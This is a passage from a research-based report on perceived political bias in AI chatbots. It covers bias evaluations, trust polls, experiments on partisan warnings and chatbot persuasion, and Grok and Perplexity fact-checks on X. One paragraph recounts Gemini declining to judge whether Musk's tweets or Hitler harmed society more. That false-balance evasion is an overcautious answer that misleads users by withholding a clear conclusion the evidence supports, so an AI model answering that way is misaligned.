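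Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, a pattern called the hostile media effect. This probably explains some of the chatbot ratings, but if it explained all of them, Democrats would have seen the answers as leaning right. Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that an answer is biased, either. A Democrat who says that a report of falling crime under a Democratic president "leans Democratic" may only mean that the news helps Democrats.

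Suppose unemployment has risen from 4.0% to 4.4% in a year under a Republican president. Someone asks a chatbot how the economy is doing, and it begins with those figures. A Republican reader complains that the answer is slanted. Anyone can check the figures against the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and if they match, the chatbot hasn't made a factual error. The complaint could still be fair if the chatbot ignored a large rise in wages, picked the starting date that made the increase look worst, or blamed the president without evidence.

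One way to test a chatbot for political bias is to give it the same economic figures twice, once with a Republican president and once with a Democrat. If it begins with wages only when the president is a Democrat, it is biased, even if every number in both answers is correct. If both answers are the same and a reader objects only to the one about the Republican, he is probably objecting to the facts.

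Researchers could do something similar with readers by showing them accurate statistics in identical wording, some awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats, and asking whether each answer is slanted. If people mostly see bias in the figures that hurt their own party, they are probably reacting to unwelcome news. If independents and people whose party the figures help also complain, the wording or the choice of figures is more likely to be at fault.

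A selection of true facts can still favour one side, so checking each fact is not enough. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people's opinions shifted after they read AI summaries of history, even when the summaries were accurate and the questions neutral. A chatbot can have the same effect with official statistics, because agencies publish thousands and it has to choose a few.

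Institutional judgements are harder to test in this way, because there may be no agreed record to compare them with. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models look left-leaning partly because they learn to defer to scientific journals, public health agencies and the mainstream press. A model may sound like a Democrat just by reporting the expert consensus on climate change or vaccines.

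If so, anchoring could lead Republicans to see more slant, because it makes that deference more visible. But the effect would depend on the source. The Trump administration changed federal vaccine advice, so a chatbot that follows the government may give different answers from one that follows most medical experts, and people could see either as partisan.

Trying to avoid every complaint of slant could also make answers worse. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall argues that models should set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values, but say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. A neutral tone is much more appropriate for a question about the death penalty than for one about who won Georgia in 2020.

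### Scoring answers without readers

AI companies usually measure political bias by having another AI model grade the answers. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

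- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4o and o3. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones.

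OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, almost 10% of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still hold; if one in 100 were, the limit would be 1%. The evaluation also left out web search, so it doesn't test whether ChatGPT chooses its sources fairly, which matters most for an answer that cites official records.

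Hall objects to companies grading themselves. He considers these evaluations serious work, but his group found that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from those of human readers. He also doubts that the public would accept a company's verdict on its own product, even if the two sets of ratings agreed.

Using another company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes checking the company's own grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having GPT-5 grade answers to 250 of the same prompts. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is fair treatment.

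Independent researchers have often given models political quizzes. David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand has used these quizzes, but accepts that they have biases of their own and that people rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of answers. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* therefore combines four methods, one of which compares the models' language with that of Republican and Democratic politicians. In research that Rozado presented at the Hoover Institution, many of the most popular models consistently took left-of-centre positions and cited left-leaning figures more often than right-wing ones.

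According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers in a June 2026 Washington Post test contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

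But the Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. The LessWrong essay reports a rerun of the test on two of the models with fewer restrictions. The last row of the table also leaves out questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats took the supposedly left-wing position or fewer than 30% of Republicans took the right-wing one. One such question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources.

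| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original test | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The rerun doesn't rule out a slant. A reader commented under the essay that a model could mention both sides every time and still always prefer the left-wing policy. AI graders checked the rerun's final set of answers for this and found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, with only about one in ten taking a solidly left-wing position overall.

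Other tests also give different results depending on their design. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which covers 66 models, found that the same models could look progressive by one measure and centrist by another. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six chatbots during Sweden's election campaign, GPT usually gave balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often supported the proposal in question. The chatbots' positions tended to be closest to those of the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. A company could truthfully report that its model was balanced and still disappoint readers who live in another country or ask for a short answer.

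### How far people trust AI at all

Few Americans trust chatbots as sources on government, and political bias is only one reason to doubt them. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what AI chatbots tell them about the government, and 71% had little or none. Chatbots ranked last of 15 sources, below federal agencies, businesses, podcasts and social media.

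Yet people are becoming less sceptical of AI information in general. The share who were not confident that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Most of the change was a move to "somewhat" confident, and only 9% were very or extremely confident.

These results are compatible, because someone may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form but not to describe what the government is doing. Inexperience may also contribute to the distrust, since 78% of people get news about the government from chatbots less than once a week or never. Many of the 71% who distrust chatbots on the subject may have hardly used them for it.

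People seem especially reluctant to treat a chatbot as an authority. Only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if an AI had verified it, compared with 19% if federal agencies had verified it and 60% if it was based on data. A chatbot may therefore earn more trust by showing people the data than by telling them it has verified the information.

The published results on AI aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether Republicans distrust chatbots more than Democrats do. They also don't show how much of the distrust is about politics. People can have good nonpolitical reasons for doubt, such as having seen a chatbot invent a court case.

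### What the government will buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Companies must also provide documents about their models and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. These reports reflect what users see as bias, so officials will still have to separate complaints about biased answers from complaints about unwelcome facts.

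The order doesn't seem to have moved most chatbots to the right. Researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. They warn that making chatbots more conservative to please officials would also undermine trust. Democrats in particular might then suspect a chatbot of flattering the administration, even when it accurately quoted government figures.

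## Does perceived bias weaken what people learn from a chatbot?

People learn less from a chatbot after reading that it favours the other party. In the main experiment on this question, a strongly worded warning cut the chatbot's effect on beliefs by 28%. A chatbot that visibly relies on the other side's news outlets seems to lose less influence, at least when it judges whether a headline is true. AI can start with an advantage, because some people who distrust journalists take a warning more seriously when they think an AI issued it. All of this evidence is American.

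### When an AI label helps

In May 2023, Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 Facebook or Twitter users eight posts each, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other four groups saw a warning on every false post, and each group's warnings came from a different source, either the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts, and the differences between them were small over the whole sample.

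The differences were larger among people with little trust in news organisations. For them, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations and the fact-checkers' warning lowered it by 0.21. The platform's warning had no significant effect. Among people who trusted news organisations more, the AI warning did no better than the others. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media".

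Trust in the news made more difference than politics. Horne found no significant difference in how the warnings worked on conservatives and liberals. But only about 420 participants were conservative, or roughly 84 in each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, studied only Republicans in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. She expected AI labels to do worse than fact-checkers' labels, because a 2020 experiment had found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false stories. In September 2025 she showed 1,450 participants 17 invented posts on a page that looked like Facebook. Twelve of the posts endorsed false or misleading statements that Donald Trump had really made. Participants could like, share or comment on each post.

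Among the 1,209 people who reacted to at least one post, the chance of engaging with an unlabelled false post was 57.5%. A label from an AI lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, a label from other users by 2.1 and a label from independent fact-checkers by 1.0, though the fact-checkers' effect was not statistically significant. The AI label's effect was 1.3 points larger than the fact-checkers', a significant difference that remained so when Hegemann weighted the sample to match Republicans nationally.

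In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann concludes that independent fact-checkers didn't change what Republicans did. That is a little too strong, because when she included people who hadn't reacted to anything, the fact-checkers' label reduced engagement by 1.5 points, a significant result. All of these effects are small, and people may like a post for reasons other than believing it. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

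Being labeled as AI gives a chatbot less of an advantage when it has room to make an argument. For *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Natasha Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief and had them discuss it with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. They told some participants they were talking to ChatGPT, some that it was an expert, and some that it was another participant who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their false beliefs in all three cases, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. Those who thought they were talking to an expert changed their beliefs more than those who thought they were talking to a fellow participant, but those who knew it was ChatGPT did not. People who considered AI especially objective or knowledgeable didn't respond more strongly to the ChatGPT label.

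Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, gives the example of someone who chose the statement that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election before the conversation and the statement that there was none afterward. The conversations worked on every false belief associated with Democrats and on most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid vaccines.

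Other experiments suggest that people respond to an argument much the same way whether they think a human or an AI produced it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought it was human. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a study of more than 1,500 Americans who read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

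An AI's reputation for neutrality can help a bare warning label, because people have little to judge except the source. The source matters less in a conversation, where the AI gives them reasons. This fits Dan Williams's view that chatbots persuade mainly by explaining. But nobody attacked the AI in any of these experiments, and Goel warns that its influence could weaken if public trust in it falls.

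### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

Two political scientists at Leiden University, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, tested what such an attack does. Their *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

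- the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
- every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen
- trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

Of the 2,414 people who answered the first questions, 93% held at least one of these beliefs with moderate conviction or more. Some of the beliefs are more common among Republicans and others among Democrats.

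Participants discussed one of their beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. A control group saw only a waiting screen, and another group read a general notice that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral and that people should treat their answers as helpful tools.

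The other two groups read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. In the milder version, Republicans read that its training text included a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats read the same about right-leaning material. The stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The facts about Altman and the photographs were real, so a politician of either party could make a similar attack without inventing anything about him.

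The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The warnings therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 23% and 28%. These estimates are fairly imprecise, and the true reduction from the stronger warning could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

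People who read the stronger warning therefore still learned a lot. The loss is comparable to that from Paul Manafort's rebuttal in Nyhan and colleagues' crime experiment, although Manafort attacked the figures, whereas this warning was about the chatbot.

In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. In the groups that saw warnings, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The stronger warning seemed to affect Democrats slightly more, perhaps because fewer of them had already heard such complaints, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not find that the warnings worked better on strong partisans, people who especially disliked the other party or people who already distrusted AI. With just over 500 people in each group, the experiment was better suited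 to measuring the average effect than to comparing these subgroups.

### Arguing back

To check whether the warnings made people stop listening, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, but were not noticeably more dismissive.

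The researchers see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, with people defending themselves against a source from the other side. That may be right, but someone who simply wants the truth also has good reason to ask harder questions of a source that she has just learned may be biased. Another result fits the motivated account less well. If people were protecting their party's positions, the warnings should have mattered mainly for beliefs that their own party holds. They also reduced persuasion on beliefs that went against the party line, such as a Republican's support for rent control. (The supplement to the study confusingly counts rent control as a Republican position, although the main text uses it as an example of a belief that is out of line for Republicans.)

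The stronger warning also made people less likely to say they would use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. It lowered their general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers didn't check whether people actually used ChatGPT less afterward.

It isn't clear how well these results apply to official records. A consensus among economists is an institutional judgement, and some of the six beliefs, such as the one about government budgets, depend partly on what a person wants the government to do. The conversations also didn't have to include links, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations would reduce the warning's effect. It measured only the effect of one warning read moments before one conversation. Outside an experiment, people may have forgotten an attack on a chatbot by the time they ask it a question, or they may have heard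 the attack many times.

### Warnings that name no party

The general notice about bias had no detectable effect. The experiment could have missed a reduction in persuasion of up to about a sixth, but the notice clearly did less than the partisan warnings. The notice was rather reassuring, so this result doesn't show that only partisan attacks matter. It told people that ChatGPT's training data represented many viewpoints, that its makers had designed it to give balanced answers and that they were working to reduce any bias.

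*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to change their minds about housing policy or one of fifteen other issues, such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. Some participants first read that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to manipulate users, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

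This warning didn't mention a party, yet it cut the change in people's attitudes by about 46%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

So a warning can work without mentioning party, as long as it gives people reason to suspect a motive. An instruction to persuade can be as good a reason as partisan bias to discount a chatbot's argument.

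Orchinik and Rand's warning was also accurate, since their chatbots were trying to persuade. If a company put the same warning above every answer, people might learn less from a correct unemployment figure too. The researchers note that warnings may work differently when a chatbot corrects a factual belief, which they did not test.

People who notice a slant for themselves may not be much better protected. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Republicans and Democrats to divide a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants then discussed their budgets with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by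 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because people who notice bias may differ in other ways from those who don't. The model, GPT-3.5, is also very old. Noticing that a chatbot leans one way is different from reading that it is biased against one's own side and that the head of the company funds the other party.

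In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Republicans and Democrats discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that presented itself as a Republican or a Democrat and either agreed or disagreed with them. People's positions ended up much the same whichever version they talked to. There was little persuasion for a party label to weaken, so this result doesn't show that the label is harmless.

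### Fact-checks from left- and right-leaning bots

The experiments closest to a chatbot citing sources come from He and colleagues. They built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and the researchers told each to reflect the matching political outlook. Each bot had to give a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then explain it in under 300 words and cite at least three sources. Each citation was coloured blue or red to show the outlet's politics.

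In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those that suited Democrats and those that suited Republicans. Participants then checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, asking as many questions as they liked, and rated each headline again. The researchers didn't say that the bots had political leanings, but they listed some of the outlets each would use: The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for one, and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the other. Most participants worked out which way each bot leaned.

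A second study of 293 people was similar, except that participants chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows the average change in trust in each study.

| Headline and verdict | Used both bots | Chose one bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
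| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts made people's judgments of headlines much more accurate, as fact-checks by humans do. Wrong verdicts made those judgments less accurate, and they lowered trust in true headlines about as much as correct verdicts raised it. Even a verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, though its effect on true headlines was inconsistent.

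Wrong verdicts were fairly uncommon. The left-leaning bot correctly judged about 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot about 80% to 86%. The difference was smaller on false headlines. Ordinary chatbots may do worse. In an earlier study cited by He and colleagues, ChatGPT without web search called only 15% of true headlines true.

No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change could come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the errors. Bots probably made more mistakes on confusing headlines, which people may have been more willing to reconsider.

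How people saw the bot's politics made little difference to these results. When the bot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by about the same amount whether people saw it as close to their own views or far from them. When it correctly called a headline true, trust rose slightly more if people saw the bot as on their own side. The difference was clearest for true headlines that suited the other party, where a bot that people saw as politically distant raised trust less than one they saw as fairly moderate.

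A Bayesian who suspects that a source favours one side should discount only the news that suits that side. Consistent with this, participants accepted true headlines from politically distant bots when the headlines suited their own side. But a conservative Bayesian should also be sceptical when a left-leaning bot rejects a headline that embarrasses Democrats, and there was no sign of this. Bayesian reasoning therefore explains only part of the pattern.

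The two bots were also less different than their source lists suggest. He and colleagues told both to include one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check, whenever possible. When the right-leaning bot cited Snopes, conservatives may have accepted the fact-checker's conclusion from a bot they liked, or they may have ignored Snopes and accepted the rest of the answer. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also can't show how people would respond to bots that relied only on partisan outlets and disagreed with each other about the facts.

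Correct verdicts helped both liberals and conservatives but did not bring them much closer together. In the first study, conservatives began with somewhat less trust than liberals in true headlines that fact-checkers had examined, and the difference was about the same after the bots confirmed the headlines. He and colleagues suggest that distrust of sites such as Snopes may partly explain the remaining gap. But the gap existed before anyone used a bot, so it could equally reflect what people already thought of the headlines.

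### Why the results differ

DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that perceived bias meaningfully weakens a chatbot, while He and colleagues conclude that a bot's politics matter little. This disagreement is partly a matter of wording, because the effects they found are similar in size. In He and colleagues' first study, a politically matched bot had an advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations on true headlines, by a rough conversion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning had an effect of 0.22. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for trust in headlines and the second is for agreement with economic beliefs.

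The results for false headlines, where the bot's politics made no detectable difference, do need another explanation. One likely reason is that people learned about the bias in different ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read an explicit claim that ChatGPT might be biased against their views, and some also read about the donations of the man in charge. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw a list of news outlets. An attack on a chatbot suggests that it will misreport whether something happened, while a Democrat who sees Fox News on a list of outlets may conclude only that the bot leans right.

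The tasks also differed. Someone who makes a case for free trade chooses which arguments to include, and the listener can't easily tell what is missing. A bot that judges a headline has less room to slant its answer, because the event either happened or it didn't, and anyone can open the links. People may reasonably worry more about bias in an argument than in a headline check. They also tend to have held their views on immigration or rent control for years, while many were probably seeing a given headline for the first time.

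If this is right, perceived bias should do less damage when a chatbot reports a certified vote count than when it explains why unemployment rose. A single answer often includes both a figure and an explanation. A Republican might accept that unemployment rose but reject the chatbot's claim that tariffs caused it, especially after hearing that its maker supports Democrats. Separating the figure from the explanation might keep distrust of one from spreading to the other, though none of these experiments tested that.

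Researchers could test the role of the attack fairly easily by showing people the stronger warning about Altman and then having ChatGPT either judge a headline or argue about economic policy, using the same kinds of sources for both. If the warning reduced persuasion only in the policy argument, the task would explain the difference. If it reduced persuasion in both, the explicit attack would be the more likely cause. A company's reputation may also matter. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that when people knew which model had written a fact-check, their reactions split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

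### The bot people choose

He and colleagues let people choose between a left-leaning bot that relied on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC and a right-leaning bot that relied on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose the left-leaning bot, but only about one liberal in nine chose the right-leaning one. Because the study included only about 106 conservatives, their figure could be off by about nine points in either direction.

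People chose between lists of news outlets, not between well-known chatbots with different prices and abilities, so politics probably influenced them more than it would outside an experiment. In the first study, people who had to use a bot from the other side learned almost as much from it as from their own, but when given the choice in this study, most liberals and conservatives avoided it. Their choice also affected the accuracy of what they learned, because the right-leaning bot made slightly more mistakes and people tended to believe them.

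## Do Republicans and Democrats choose different chatbots?

On the social media platform X, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats are somewhat more likely to ask Perplexity. But many people from both parties use each bot, and both bots rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats'. There is much less evidence on party differences in the use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people mostly use in private.

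### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag one of the two bots and ask whether the post is true. The bot then answers in public. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025 for *@Grok Is This True?*. Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The February 2026 version of the paper reports 1,671,841 requests. The latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds Lin and Pennycook as authors. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its count as 1,555,275.

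X doesn't record its users' party, so researchers infer it from the accounts. "Republicans" here are accounts that appear to lean Republican, and the researchers will have misclassified some of them. If those mistakes were random, the real difference between the parties would be larger than measured.

When Rand announced an early version of the paper, he wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. If those percentages compare the numbers of users from each party, Grok had roughly two Democratic users for every three Republicans, and about 54% of Perplexity's partisan users were Democrats.

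Many of these people may not have chosen a chatbot as a source of facts. Someone might tag Grok only to mock another user, for example. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. About 80% of the prompts were replies within an existing conversation, and 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, though some of them probably asked more often, because the sample left out many exchanges. Wack and Warren used an AI model to judge whether requests from early 2026 were sincere, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

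### How often the two bots agree

Grok and Perplexity both received requests about some of the same posts. According to the February version, they gave the same verdict on these posts 52.6% of the time and strongly disagreed 13.6% of the time, meaning one called the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, presumably one bot took a side and the other was uncertain. If so, the bots contradicted each other in at least a fifth of the cases where both took a side.

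Wack and Warren found similar agreement when they gave a Perplexity search model a sample of posts that Grok had already judged and asked whether each post's central claim was accurate. When the model could reach an answer, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts.

These disagreements don't necessarily mean that the bots rely on different records, because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand had three fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok's verdicts on X agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the latest version of the study, which uses 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok 3 therefore agreed with a fact-checker almost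 as often as another professional would have, which is a fairly low standard.

Musk disliked that Grok 3 kept contradicting him, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. In Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Rand said Grok 4 agreed with fact-checkers about as often as Grok 3 and still found Republicans wrong more often than Democrats.

Users of both parties were also more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. So a Republican who prefers Grok to Perplexity is not getting a fact-checker that sides with Republicans. Rand points to earlier research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated the news that Republicans shared as less accurate. That research offers a reply to critics who might say that both bots have learned the bias of professional fact-checkers.

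Two bots could also cite the same record, such as the FBI's count of violent crimes, and still disagree about whether "crime is out of control" is true. Readers often can't tell which record an answer relies on, because Grok seldom identifies one. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

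### What happens when people see Grok's name

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran a preregistered experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by the bots. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants could see that Grok had written a fact-check, their reactions split by party. Perplexity's name had no such effect. Rand said trust in Grok was also highly polarised.

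The split seems to come more from Grok's reputation than from its answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of any major model's. Republicans who like Grok may be responding to its owner, or to his promise that it would not be "woke", and may not have compared its answers with other chatbots'.

In the podcast interview, Rand describes an unpublished experiment that suggests otherwise. Before an AI tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, the researchers told Democrats it had learned from Republican politicians, Fox and Breitbart, and told Republicans it had learned from Democratic politicians, MSNBC and CNN. People considered the AI more biased but changed their beliefs just as much. Rand suggests that the source matters less when the content is very convincing. A fact-check on X is usually much shorter than a conversation, so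 readers may have to rely more on the AI's name.

People who would ignore an unwelcome official record elsewhere might pay attention to it if it came from a chatbot they prefer. But a Republican who trusts Grok may accept that it has quoted the Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly and still doubt the Bureau.

### Party, age and platform

Grok is built into X, so some of its Republican following may reflect who uses X. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found that the platform lost Democratic users over those years but kept its Republicans, and that posting there came to lean Republican. Asking Grok a question in public requires posting, so more of those requests would probably come from Republicans even if nobody cared about Grok's politics.

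But Perplexity's bot is on the same platform, and more of its requests come from Democrats than from Republicans, so the make-up of X can't explain the difference between the two bots. Education or an interest in technology might, because Grok is X's own assistant, while people who tag Perplexity have to know about another company's product. If those people are more likely to have degrees, they will also be more likely to be Democrats, whatever they think of Musk. A fair comparison would use Republicans and Democrats of the same age and education who use X equally often.

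Convenience also matters. Wack and Warren found that Grok typically answered within a minute. X's Community Notes produced a note in only a few cases, a median of 7.3 hours after the first request for one.

There is much less survey data on the chatbots people use outside social media. In a poll of 2,102 adult citizens in May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 10% had got news from ChatGPT in the past month, 7% from Gemini and 2% from Claude. YouGov's report doesn't break these users down by party or give a figure for Grok. It does show that Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to trust X, and that Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, is the social network Republicans trust most and Democrats trust least.

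Among adults under 45, 16% got news from ChatGPT, which implies a figure of roughly 5% among older adults. If half of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were under 45, and politics had no influence on who uses ChatGPT, about 10.5% of Democrats and 9.4% of Republicans would get news from it. Age alone would therefore produce a gap of about one point, which is too small for a poll of this size to detect and would not explain a gap of ten points.

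Political boycotts might lead Republicans and Democrats to choose different chatbots. A campaign called QuitGPT, for example, urges people to cancel ChatGPT over its maker's political ties. Criticism of this kind can affect what people say they will do. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a warning about bias made participants less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again. But we can't tell from a count of pledges or cancellations how many people belong to each party, how many come back, or how many would have left anyway for a cheaper or better product. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may also get much the same facts from a company she prefers.

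### Truth Social's AI search

In August 2025 Trump's media company added an AI search tool, Truth Search AI, to Truth Social. The tool runs on technology from Perplexity, whose bot attracts more Democrats than Republicans on X. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) warned that users might see results only from a narrow set of typically pro-Trump outlets. *Truth Social’s new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News* describes tests in which every link went to a conservative publication, and most went to Fox.

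The tool's answers were less favorable to Trump than its links were. Within days of the launch, Harwell (2025) reported in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that its answers contradicted the president on tariffs, the 2020 election and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. According to Particle.news' *Truth Social’s AI Produces Fact-Based Rebuttals to Trump’s Claims*, the tool also used FBI and Justice Department figures to report that crime was falling.

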